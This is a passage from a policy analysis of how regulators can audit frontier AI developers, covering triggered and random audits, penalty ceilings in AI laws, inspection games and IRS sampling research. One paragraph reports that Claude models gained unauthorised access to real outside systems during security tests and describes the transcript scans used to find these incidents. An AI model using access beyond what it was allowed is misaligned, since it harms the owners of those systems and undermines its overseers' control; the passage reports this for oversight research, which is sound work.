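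Outside criticism would therefore be a poor trigger on its own. In May, METR (2026) had also concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. A regulator that audited every developer whose risk report drew such an objection would have flagged Anthropic both times, though there was no sign that Anthropic had misreported anything. The regulator might never flag a developer that published too little for anyone to criticise.

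Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety that others can cleanly verify or falsify. A regulator could require such claims, for example by making developers list every run of a safety test with its date, model version and result. Leaving out a bad result would then make the list false, and auditors could check it against the logs. The overall judgement of risk would still be open to dispute, but a developer would have fewer ways to support its judgement with selected evidence.

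### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A regulator can also wait for developers to report incidents, but developers can report only what they have noticed, and they can miss a serious event even when they search their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed three of them in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts of model activity. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, among transcripts the search had missed.

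The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The scan found all four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar severity, but this doesn't show how many unknown incidents it missed. Almost none of the flagged transcripts contained anything as serious, so the first stage's false-flag rate was also roughly 1.9%. Human auditors could not have read 9.2 million transcripts. No one was trying to hide the incidents from the scan, whereas a developer might try to hide them from a regulator.

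Faults in safeguards can go unnoticed for even longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated safety filter, that it hadn't spotted earlier. A late report is therefore weak evidence of concealment. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, because a developer that searches harder will find more to report. If each report made an audit more likely, developers would have a reason to stop searching.

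Employees can reveal almost any kind of violation, including a dishonest judgement that no instrument could detect. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

A violation is much more likely to be reported when many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. If ten people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10%. With 100 people it is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. Whistleblowing is therefore a better warning sign of a secret data centre, which takes many people to build and run, than of two managers removing a paragraph from a safety report. The real chances will be lower if the company confides only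 in people it trusts.

Scher suggests regular signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each confirming that no prohibited research is under way. This would increase the number of people who have to lie to hide a violation. Honest employees can still raise false alarms, because they may misunderstand a project or see only part of it. Scher argues that even unreliable signals, such as polygraph results, could usefully prompt further investigation. That is reasonable if the investigation can clear innocent people, but many of them will be investigated if the signal is weak.

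### Signals by type of violation

The separation ratings in the table are judgements based on this evidence, not measurements. They assume that the regulator has the access each signal requires.

| Violation | Likely separation | Main innocent explanation | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more | High without concealment, uncertain with it | Cryptocurrency mine or industrial site | One classifier with a 100% hit rate above 10 MW and no false-flag rate given |
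| Undeclared facility of 1,000 H100-equivalents or fewer | Low, and close to none at 100 | Ordinary commercial building | The same classifier, which missed all four small sites |
| Diversion of registered chips | High with reliable counts or secure location checks | Failure, repair or a slow network | Expert assessment |
| Unreported training run at a declared site | Low from power alone, higher with verified logs | Permitted job with similar power use, or idle time | Expert assessment, with key methods still in development |
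| False record of a computation | High if results reproduce exactly and faults are rare | Hardware or software fault | Proposed design that still needs testing for false positives |
| Selective reporting of safety tests | Low from the report alone, higher with original logs | Discarded faulty test or different model version | Reasoning from what auditors can compare |
| Unreported incident | Low from outside, higher with access to logs | Developer hasn't noticed it | One developer's scan of its own records, which found all four known cases |
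| Dishonest judgement of risk | Very low unless an insider reports it | Honest disagreement about ambiguous evidence | METR's reviews of one developer |

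## Combining triggered and random audits

A regulator can audit every flagged case and a random share of the unflagged ones. That share is the *random floor*, *f*. Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits would likewise mix random selection with signs of risk. Under the combined rule, a violation escapes an audit only if it raises no flag and the random draw misses it too. If the trigger flags violation *i* with probability *h*ᵢ, a risk-neutral developer complies when

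[*h*ᵢ + (1 − *h*ᵢ) × *f*] × *a*ᵢ ≥ (*g*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ) / *L*  for every available way *i*.

This is the earlier condition for disguised violations with the floor added. If a developer can hide a violation so well that it never raises a flag, *h*ᵢ is zero and only the floor can deter it:

*f* ≥ (*g* − *c*) / (*L* × *a*).

The floor therefore depends on what the developer still gains after spending resources on concealment. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove a matching result for their loan applicant, who stops lying once the detection probability times the stakes is at least what the lie saves. In the earlier example, lying about assets saves 0.4 and the stakes are 2, so the lender has to detect 20% of such lies. If the lie saved only 0.1, 5% would be enough.

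### How high the floor has to be

The running example gives the same two percentages if audits are perfect and open violations score 60 on average, two standard deviations above compliant runs. A developer gains 20 from an open violation and loses 100 if caught, so deterring it requires a 20% chance of an audit. If hiding the violation completely reduces the gain by 15, the developer has only 5 left to gain, and a floor of 5% is enough to deter it.

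The 5% floor of random audits also covers open violations, so the trigger has to flag only about 16% of them to bring their total chance of an audit to 20%. A threshold of 70 achieves this and flags about 0.13% of compliant runs. Auditing those runs and 5% of the rest takes 51 audits per 1,000 runs. Using the trigger alone would take only two per 1,000, but every developer able to hide a violation would then hide it.

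| Cost of hiding a violation | Gain left | Floor | Audits per 1,000 runs, combined | Audits per 1,000 runs, random only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20% | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 15 | 15% | 150 | 200 |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 101 | 200 |
| 15 | 5 | 5% | 51 | 200 |
| 20 | 0 | none | 2 | 200 |

These figures are calculated from invented costs and distributions. If concealment costs developers nothing, the minimum random audit rate has to be 20%. That rate also deters open violations, so the trigger does not reduce the auditing needed for deterrence. The trigger may still be worth keeping to find mistakes.

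In the earlier example where a full disguise cost 8, the regulator deterred disguised violations by lowering the threshold until it flagged 12% of honest runs. A 12% floor takes about the same number of audits. The lower threshold works only if disguised violations still cross it as often as honest runs do. The floor also deters a developer that can keep every score below the threshold.

Partial concealment can make the combined rule require more audits. Suppose a developer can also pay 3 to bring the average score of a violation down to 50. It would still gain 17 from the violation, so deterring it takes a 17% chance of an audit. With a threshold of 70 and a 5% floor, that chance is only about 7%, and the partly hidden violation is still profitable. The regulator would have to lower the threshold to about 61.4, which raises the number of audits from 51 to 65. A regulator that checked only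 the fully open and fully hidden versions would miss this.

A hidden violation may also be harder to find once auditors arrive. If they find only one in four hidden violations, the floor in the example rises from 5% to 20%, even though hiding the violation still costs 15. So the *a* in the formula is the accuracy of audits against hidden violations, which could be well below their average accuracy.

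The regulator also has to estimate the cost of concealment. If it estimates 10 when the true cost is 15, it carries out about 50 unnecessary audits per 1,000 runs. If it estimates 15 when the true cost is 10, its 5% floor leaves hidden violations profitable for every developer in the example. A cautious regulator would therefore use a low estimate, especially if AI is making concealment cheaper.

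### When developers supply the data used for targeting

A trigger may depend on how a developer describes its own work. For example, a regulator might audit computing jobs labelled as training more often than jobs labelled as answering users, which would give developers a reason to mislabel training.

Hämäläinen and colleagues study this problem in taxation. Their tax authority can audit a firm's profits or carry out a cheaper check on how the firm classified its activities. In one example, the authority audits a firm's profits if the firm reports less than a certain threshold, which is high for firms with ordinary expenses and lower for firms with research expenses. A firm with ordinary expenses could relabel them as research and understate its profit, reporting just enough to avoid a profit audit.

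To prevent this, the authority has to expose every report below the higher cutoff to either a profit audit or a label check. It checks the labels on research reports that fall between the two cutoffs, and a false label leads to a full profit audit. These checks can become expensive because research firms with larger profits also report the lowest figure that avoids a profit audit, so the authority has to check their labels too. Trusting the labels without checking them can be worse than ignoring them. In some cases the authority does better to drop the lower cutoff and rely on profit audits for all reports below the higher one.

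An AI regulator could apply the same approach by checking the logs of some jobs that developers say are not training, and fully auditing those with false labels. According to Hämäläinen and colleagues, firms under the best policy still cluster at the profit cutoffs but do not crowd into the favourably treated category. So if many developers suddenly described their work as answering users after the regulator began auditing training more closely, the label checks would probably be too weak.

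### Auditing reports on a limited budget

The floor calculation assumes the regulator can carry out every audit the rule requires. Das and colleagues analyse an authority with a fixed budget of audits, where people can make claims of different value. They find a critical budget, equal to the number of claimants multiplied by the difference in payment between the highest and next-highest claims, divided by the penalty. At or below this level, everyone making the highest claim is an equilibrium under any audit policy within the budget. The authority's best policy is to use all its audits on the highest claims.

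Suppose 1,000 developers each report that a model passed or failed a safety test. A reported pass is worth 20 more than a reported failure, and the penalty for a false pass is 100. The critical budget is therefore 200 audits, or 20% of the total. If 300 developers honestly report failures, the regulator needs to audit only 20% of the other 700 reports, or 140. But if the regulator had capacity for only 150 audits and all 1,000 developers reported a pass, each would face a 15% chance of an audit. The expected penalty for lying would be 15, less than the gain of 20. To exclude that outcome, the regulator needs capacity for more than 200 audits, even though it expects to use only 140.

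For budgets above the critical level, Das and colleagues construct a policy that guarantees the best result the budget allows, even if claimants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the authority. Under this policy, if the overall pattern of reports differs from the one the authority was aiming for, and more people make the highest claim than qualify for it, the authority moves its entire budget to auditing those claims.

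This doesn't contradict their finding that an authority gains nothing by responding to the pattern of reports, because that finding applies when the authority can buy as many audits as it wants at a fixed price per audit. It also assumes that penalties rise no faster, in percentage terms, than the payments people claim. For a fixed budget, Das and colleagues study only policies that respond to reports, because a plan made in advance could assign more audits to a category than it has claims. They therefore don't show that such a plan would work equally well.

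If an authority wants to minimize the largest possible gain from lying, it should first audit the claims that would be most profitable to make falsely, then spread further audits so that several kinds of lie become equally unattractive. If the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, it should audit all reports that qualify for acceptance at the same rate. A regulator that has no other information to distinguish between reported passes should therefore choose among them at random.

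These results may not apply well to frontier AI, which has so few developers that one company's reports could noticeably change the overall pattern. Das and colleagues leave the cases of few claimants and imperfect audits as open problems.

### Small and serious violations

A random audit of a developer's records might reveal a late filing, a missing log or a falsified safety test. The regulator chooses the target before it knows which of these it will find, so it cannot audit serious violations more often than minor ones. When it responds to reports of particular violations, it can investigate the serious ones more often, because it already has some idea of how serious each one is.

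Mookherjee and Png (1992) draw on this difference in *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law*. They conclude that a regulator that has to monitor should deter smaller offences by monitoring alone, with fines that rise with severity. For larger offences, it should set the maximum fine and vary how often it investigates.

In *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain the rising fines with the example of a police officer who watches a road and may notice littering as well as speeding. Every offence the officer might see has the same probability of detection. If that probability is 5%, the fine for an offence that does $1 million of harm should be $20 million, so that the expected fine equals the harm. The fine grows in proportion to the harm until it reaches the legal or practical maximum. *Specific versus General Enforcement of Law* (1991) finds that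 extreme sanctions for every offence are best only when the authority detects each kind of offence through a separate effort.

Another reason not to impose the maximum fine for every violation is that a developer has less reason to choose a less harmful violation, such as a late report instead of a false one, if it would lose just as much for either. Polinsky and Shavell call the effect of a higher sanction for the more harmful act *marginal deterrence*.

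Suppose random audits of AI developers detect 5% of all violations and the largest loss the regulator can impose is 100. Deterring a violation that gains the developer 1 requires a loss of 20. Deterring one that gains 5 requires the full 100, so random audits alone can't deter anything more profitable. For a violation that gains 20, suspicion-triggered investigations have to raise the total detection probability to 20%, and for one that gains 60, to 60%.

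But investigations can deter a violation only if a report or something else alerts the regulator to it. Mookherjee and Png find that the regulator must monitor if some offences are not adequately reported, or if investigation is too costly. This is a serious problem for AI, because even a large violation may go unnoticed outside the company. Users may complain about a model that leaks their data, but they can't report a dangerous test result that they never saw. In the example, if nobody reports a violation that gains 20, random audits have to detect 20% of such violations rather than 5%. Random audits must therefore detect enough violations to deter the most profitable one that is likely to go unreported, even if it is also one of the most serious.

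### Measuring what the flags miss

Random audits also provide information that audits of flagged runs can't. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs break the rule, the trigger flags 40 of these and 30 compliant runs, and audits always classify runs correctly. A regulator that audits only flagged runs finds 40 violations in 70 audits, so it learns that 57% of its flags are correct. But it can't tell that 10% of all runs break the rule, or that the trigger flags 40% of violations (its hit rate), because it doesn't know how many violations the trigger missed.

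If the regulator also audits 100 of the 930 unflagged runs at random, it should find about six or seven violations. Each of these audits represents 9.3 unflagged runs, so the regulator can multiply the number of violations it finds by 9.3 and add the 40 flagged violations. On average this gives the correct total of 100 and a hit rate of 40%. But the sample is small, so the estimated total could easily be anywhere between 60 and 140.

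Measuring rare violations can require a higher floor than deterring them. Suppose a regulator audits 50 of 1,000 unflagged runs at random and finds nothing. The 1,000 runs could still include 58 violations, since a 5% sample would miss all 58 about 5% of the time. The regulator would need around 260 clean audits to rule out more than about ten violations with 95% confidence. The 5% floor in the earlier example might therefore deter every hidden violation without giving the regulator enough evidence to show that it had.

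*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) studies this trade-off with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS runs random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separate risk-based audits to recover it. It trains one of its main risk scores on the results of the random audits, so those audits also help it choose targets for the risk-based ones.

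Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated the results of random audits for the tax years 2006 to 2014 as if they covered all taxpayers. Each year, a selection method could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, using 500 pieces of information about each, and the results became available a year later. The selections in the first two years were random, to give the methods initial data. The group repeated the test on 20 different subsets of the data.

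*Adaptive Bin Sampling*, a method for selecting tax returns to audit, predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find and groups the returns by that prediction. It can select a few of the highest-risk returns with certainty. For the remaining audits, it draws a group at random, with riskier groups more likely to be drawn, and then picks a return at random from that group. The method records each return's chance of selection, so it can correct its estimate of unpaid tax across all returns by counting a return with a 2% chance of selection as 50 returns and one with a 50% chance as two. The IRS could set a minimum chance for each group, which would work much like a minimum rate of random audits.

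The table compares one version of this method with several alternatives. The average error is the difference between the estimated and true average unpaid tax, as a percentage of the true figure. The spread is the standard deviation of that percentage across the 20 subsets.

| Selection and estimation method | Unpaid tax found | Average error | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
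| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from a predictive model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Auditing only the cases with the highest predictions found the most unpaid tax but gave a clearly biased estimate. Making 10% of the audits random reduced that bias by more than half. It also reduced the tax found by about 5%, though that difference was within the margin of error. Auditing entirely at random found less than a third as much tax, and more than half of those audits found almost nothing.

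Adaptive Bin Sampling had very little average error, but its estimates varied widely. In any single year, the predictive model with 10% random audits would probably have come closer to the truth. Henderson and colleagues still prefer Adaptive Bin Sampling, because nothing guarantees that a model's bias will stay small, and US agencies often need statistically valid estimates. An AI regulator would have even more reason to distrust a model's estimate, because it wouldn't have thousands of earlier audits to train the model on.

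The experiment doesn't measure deterrence, because the taxpayers had already filed their returns and couldn't respond to how each method chose its targets. Henderson and colleagues point out that deterring the whole population requires some randomness. An AI regulator using their method would need to set the minimum chance of selection high enough to deter hidden violations.

Relying on past targets can also distort future selection. A 2024 review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warned that one IRS division used past audit results to plan new audits. This could lead the division to concentrate on the kinds of return whose filers had not responded to an audit, rather than those where auditors had confirmed a violation. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it counted every inconclusive audit as a success for its trigger.

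The IRS has since moved closer to a combined system. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), its research audits for the 2021 tax year included 1,500 returns drawn at random from groups covering all taxpayers and 2,500 chosen for their likelihood of a large correction. AI models scored the returns for both samples. But the total of 4,000 was down from about 14,200 for 2015. IRS officials expected the smaller sample to make the overall estimate less certain, and were exploring whether they could add data from ordinary enforcement audits. Such a system also needs specialists, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop its AI tools, which it uses for audit selection among other tasks.

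Even perfectly random audits miss violations that the auditors fail to recognise. The IRS adjusts its figures for this, partly by accounting for differences in examiners' skill and experience. GAO reports that the adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost to individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, and that the IRS had not analysed why its auditors missed so much. An AI regulator could have a second team repeat some of its random audits in greater depth. The number of violations that only the second team found would be a minimum estimate of how many the first team had missed.

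## Penalties, mistaken findings and credible threats

A regulator can increase deterrence by auditing more runs or choosing better which ones to audit, unless the developer can keep a gain larger than the maximum penalty. Deterrence would then require a detection probability above 100%.

### Penalty ceilings in current AI laws

The EU's AI Act, as amended to July 2026, caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). The Act's higher ceiling of 7% or €35 million, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*, applies to banned AI practices, not to these providers' ordinary duties.

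The American ceilings are far lower. In California, a large frontier developer pays at most $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a statement the law forbids, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own safety framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

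Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue skips safety tests that its own framework requires, releases a model a month early and keeps $100 million in extra profit, about 12% of a month's revenue. Suppose also that the fine is its only loss.

| Ceiling | Maximum fine for this developer | Required detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $300 million | 33% |
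| New York, later violation | $3 million | 3,333% |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 10,000% |
| California, each violation | $1 million | 10,000% |

Either method of auditing could deter this violation under the EU ceiling, but neither could under the state ones. California legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was under debate, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that New York reduced its own maximums from $10 million and $30 million. Penalties of $10 million and $30 million would still have been too small in this example, because they would have required probabilities of 1,000% and 333%. Both states apply these duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company at that threshold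 takes in $1 million in about 18 hours.

A penalty that grows with the size of the project is a stronger deterrent. Under SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, penalties could reach 10% of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. If the model in the example used $1 billion of computing, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million. Perfect audits of every run would then barely be enough to deter a first violation.

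The EU's ceiling on fines equals about 11 days of turnover, so it can't deter a violation worth more than that if the developer keeps the gain. The ceiling is also based on the previous year's turnover, so for a developer whose revenue has since tripled, it is 1% of current revenue, or less than four days' worth.

Actual fines are usually smaller than the maximum. The Commission has to consider proportionality when it sets a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce the amount. *Governing AI Forgetting* cites a finding that only 1.3% of investigations by EU data-protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to fines. Many of those investigations may have found nothing wrong, so a proven violator's chance of being fined may be higher. But some authorities issued reprimands instead of fines even after confirming a violation. A developer that expects a reprimand half the time will count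 only half the fine when deciding whether to comply.

Other losses can make up for a low fine. With a detection probability of 20%, deterring the $100 million violation requires a total loss of $500 million. California's fine for a single violation is at most $1 million, so at least $499 million would have to come from lost customers, a withdrawn model or other consequences. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that refuses. Withdrawal would take away part of the developer's gain, which could matter more to it than any of the state fines.

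### Deterrence and prevention

A large penalty can make a 20% chance of detection enough to deter violations, but a developer that breaks the rule anyway will escape detection four times out of five.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how large this gap can be, using an example in which two rival countries agree to pause frontier AI development but each can secretly resume. A country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it breaks out and succeeds, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and restarts its own programme. With a 32% chance of detection in time, the average payoff from cheating is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5, about the same as from complying. A detection chance of about 32% is therefore enough to deter a breakout, even though an attempt would still succeed about 68% of the time.

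Detection also has to come early enough to matter. Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of findings per month it would produce against a cheating country. If the other side has *w* months to respond, the chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). With 12 months, deterrence requires about 0.032 findings a month, or an average wait of 31 months for the first one. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 5%, the rate would have to be ln(20) / 12, or 0.25 a month, nearly eight times as high.

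Neither country would pay for that, because in the example both would rather race than pay for monitoring that produces more than 0.056 findings a month. Even at that rate, a breakout during a 12-month window succeeds about 51% of the time. Rational countries might therefore sign and keep an agreement that would probably fail to stop a cheater.

The "clock" in the title refers to growing computing power. Both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes development can catch up faster. The follower would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. Deterrence after two years requires 0.067 findings a month, which is more than either side will pay for, and the agreement is sustainable only until month 18.9. If the leader takes a month to restart, the agreement is sustainable only until month 14.8.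 Halving the cost of monitoring extends the original limit to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. Deterrence would still differ from prevention under other values, because any detection probability below 100% leaves some chance that a violation succeeds.

For most rules, deterring nearly everyone is enough, because a violation such as a late report or a misreported test does limited damage. Occasional violations are harder to accept when the harm must not happen even once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody attempts such a violation despite the deterrent, perhaps because the gain is larger than the regulator thought. The chance of at least one success in ten years is about 8% if attempts succeed 80% of the time, and about 0.5% if they succeed 5% of the time.

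The regulator should then start from the chance of a successful violation it can tolerate, rather than from the ratio of gain to loss. This requires many more audits under both methods. Detecting 95% of violations with perfect random audits means auditing 95% of runs. In the electricity example, a trigger with a separation of one standard deviation would have to flag 74% of compliant runs to detect 95% of violations, compared with 3.3% to detect 20%. With a separation of two standard deviations, it would have to flag 36%, compared with 0.22%.

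Audits may also come too late to prevent harm. An auditor who discovers an unreported training run a year after the developer released the model can punish the developer but can't undo the release. For the worst harms, a regulator would do better to require approval before the dangerous step and use audits mainly to find developers that skipped approval.

### Mistaken findings

Auditors sometimes conclude that an honest developer broke a rule. Let *e* be the probability that an audit of a compliant run wrongly ends in a penalty. Under random audits at rate *r*, a violation is worth *g* − *raL*, as before, but compliance is now worth −*reL* instead of zero. The developer complies when

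*r* × (*a* − *e*) × *L* ≥ *g*.

Developers are deterred by the difference between their chance of being penalized if they violate the rules and their chance if they comply. This difference is Qazi's detection gap with the auditors' own errors included.

Suppose audits find 80% of violations, wrongly penalise 10% of the compliant runs they examine, and must provide a 20% probability of detection. The wrongful penalties raise the required random audit rate from 25% to 28.6%. The increase is modest, but about 29 of every 1,000 compliant runs would then incur a $100 million loss.

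Triggered audits expose fewer honest developers to error because they examine fewer of them. They deter violations when *h* × *a* minus the false-flag rate times *e* is at least *g* / *L*. At a separation of one standard deviation, the regulator needs about 49 audits per 1,000 compliant runs and wrongly penalises about five of those runs. This advantage may be smaller in practice, because the untidy records that raised the flag could also mislead the auditors. If auditors wrongly penalised half of the compliant runs they examined, about 30 in every 1,000 compliant runs would be penalised, much the same as under random audits.

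Requiring a second, independent audit before any penalty would make mistaken penalties much rarer. If the two teams' errors are unrelated, the chance that both wrongly find a violation is 1%, while the chance that both find a real one is 64%. The random audit rate then has to rise to about 32%, but the number of honest runs that end in a penalty falls from 29 in 1,000 to around three. Two teams that rely on the same faulty log would make the same mistake, so the second should use different evidence where possible.

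Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that with such errors, auditing more than is needed to deter cheating makes matters worse. In their model, more auditing makes decisions more accurate until it deters the last cheat. Beyond that point, it only penalises a larger number of honest applicants, who stop applying if auditing increases far enough. Honest AI developers could withdraw for the same reason. At 28.6% random auditing, an honest run carries an expected loss of about $2.9 million from mistaken findings, so a developer whose run is worth less than that would abandon it or move it to another country.

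They also examine how the penalty depends on who chooses it. Under the deterrence condition, a 2% chance of losing 1,000 deters as well as a 20% chance of losing 100, with a tenth of the audits. An auditor that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations therefore prefers the most severe penalty allowed and very little detection. A planner that counts this harm chooses a smaller penalty and more detection. If the gain from cheating is larger, the planner increases detection and leaves the penalty unchanged.

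That result assumes the harm of a wrongful penalty rises faster than the penalty. If it rose only in proportion, penalizing a tenth as many innocent developers ten times as heavily would do the same total harm. The assumption is plausible for AI companies, since a fine that a large developer could pay might bankrupt a small one. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti don't model appeals, which could correct some errors before they did lasting harm.

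### Why a regulator may stop auditing

All these calculations assume *commitment*, meaning that the regulator can bind itself to an audit rule and carry it out. Without it, a regulator that expects everyone to comply is tempted to stop paying for audits, and developers that foresee this have no reason to comply.

Economists call this problem the *inspection game*. Suppose audits are perfect and cost the regulator $1 million each, and finding a violation prevents $20 million of harm. A developer gains $20 million from a violation and loses $100 million if caught. No combination of fixed choices is stable. If all developers violated, the regulator would audit every run, and developers would do better to comply. But if they all complied, the regulator would audit none, and they would do better to violate.

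The game has an equilibrium only if both sides choose partly at random. Developers violate in 5% of runs, so the average audit prevents $1 million of harm, the same as it costs. The regulator audits 20% of runs, which makes violating and complying equally attractive for developers.

The share of violations therefore depends on the regulator's costs and benefits, and the audit rate depends on the developer's. Doubling the developer's loss if caught halves the audit rate and leaves the share of violations unchanged, as the table shows for 1,000 runs.

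| Situation | Audits | Violations | Missed violations | Cost of audits and missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, loss of $100 million | 200 | 50 | 40 | $1 billion |
| No commitment, loss of $200 million | 100 | 50 | 45 | $1 billion |
| Commitment, loss of $100 million | 200 | 0 | 0 | $200 million |

The higher penalty saves $100 million in audits, but five more violations escape, which also costs $100 million. Commitment saves $800 million without an increase in the penalty.

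*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of equilibrium for two AI models in training, one that answers questions and one that decides whether to audit the answers. There too, a larger penalty lowers the audit rate, and the violation rate depends on the auditor's rewards. If the auditor also loses something by auditing someone innocent, violations rise. In the example above, a cost of $5 million per innocent developer audited, perhaps from complaints and lawsuits, would raise the share of violations from 5% to 24%. Agarwal and colleagues add that this equilibrium is generally unstable when both sides adjust gradually. Audits might then lapse, violations rise and audits return, without either rate settling.

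The inspection game is a pessimistic model of a public agency, since a law can set a minimum number of audits and fund them. Public draws would also help. If a randomness beacon selects the runs and the regulator must publish the outcome of each audit, outsiders can see when the regulator skips one. The US export-control bureau was under no such check when 23 of its selected verifications never took place.

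A regulator may also keep auditing because it wants information. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, study a regulator that can't commit to an audit policy but learns from the violations it finds. Conditions switch unobserved between high-risk periods, when opportunities to violate arise, and low-risk periods. For example, a new loophole might start a high-risk period, and a fix might end it.

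A short-sighted regulator in this model audits only when its current estimate of the risk justifies the cost. It does no better on average than a regulator that ignores its data, because it collects data only where it was willing to audit anyway. Raising the penalty has no effect on violations under either policy, as in the basic inspection game.

A far-sighted regulator also values what it would learn from an audit about future risk, so it audits more than the immediate benefit justifies. Offenders who expect this violate less, and a higher penalty again reduces violations. Because the regulator wants to learn, its threat to audit is credible even without a commitment.

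Che and colleagues find that this benefit disappears if potential offenders see the same data as the regulator. Offenders can then violate more whenever the data would lead the regulator to relax, and the regulator does equally well under all three policies. This is a reason to keep risk estimates private. It also supports a random floor, because a regulator that needs random audits to estimate its trigger's hit rate has a reason to continue them when everyone seems to comply.

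The penalty also has to be credible. In Gan's example, a country that catches its rival restarts development because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. If waiting were worth more than racing, the country would wait, and its threat to restart would not deter the rival. Developers might similarly doubt a regulator's threat to withdraw a model used by millions of people.

### What missed audits teach developers

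A regulator may be willing to audit but lack the staff or access to do it. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that doesn't know which kind of inspector it faces. A constrained inspector audits at a low fixed rate. A working inspector audits more often, and even more if it tries hard, but some of its planned audits also fail to happen. With each period that passes without an audit, the firm thinks it more likely that the inspector is constrained.

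As a simplified example, suppose a constrained regulator has a 5% chance of auditing a developer each quarter, while a working regulator at full effort has a 40% chance. The developer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the regulator is constrained, so it expects an audit with a probability of 29.5%. If audits make no mistakes and a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter violations, the developer complies.

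| Quarters without an audit | Chance that the regulator is constrained | Expected audit probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 29.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 52% | 21.9% |
| 3 | 63% | 18.0% |

After three quiet quarters, the developer violates, even if the regulator is working and trying as hard as it can. Lukyanov calls this a *capacity trap*. More effort can't restore deterrence immediately because the developer sees only whether an audit takes place. An audit that finds nothing wrong can break the pattern. If one took place in the third quarter, the developer would lower its estimate of the probability that the regulator is constrained to about 12%, and would put the probability of an audit at about 36%.

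Raising the lowest audit rate helps more than raising the highest. Suppose a constrained regulator had an audit rate of 15% and a working one only 35.7%, which keeps the rate the developer initially expects at 29.5%. The developer would then violate after eight quarters without an audit, instead of three. A regulator worried about losing staff might therefore make sure it can always carry out a small number of audits.

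The calculation ignores the future profits a developer risks by cheating, but Lukyanov includes them. Risking these profits makes the developer more cautious, and if it is patient, the run of missed audits that guarantees a trap can be very long. Lukyanov proves what happens after such a run but doesn't show that one is likely.

A particular weakness of triggered audits is that honest developers see little evidence that the regulator could carry one out. If the trigger flags 3.3% of compliant runs, most of these developers will go years without an audit. The model has only one firm, but in practice developers could also learn from one another's audits if the regulator published the number it had completed, including those that found nothing. Publishing only penalties would not be enough, because there would be none to publish if every developer were deterred.

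### Paying auditors for what they find

Auditors have their own incentives. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire government-licensed private regulators. A regulator can invest in good methods, which detect 60% of unsafe companies, or save the money and detect none. Companies observe this choice before deciding whether to develop AI safely.

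A government might pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Bova and colleagues show that this fails when good detection is enough to deter unsafe development. If a regulator invests in good detection, companies behave safely, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses 1 unit of profit. A regulator that doesn't invest breaks even, so regulators learn not to invest and companies return to unsafe development. A larger bounty wouldn't change this, because a regulator that invests would still catch nobody.

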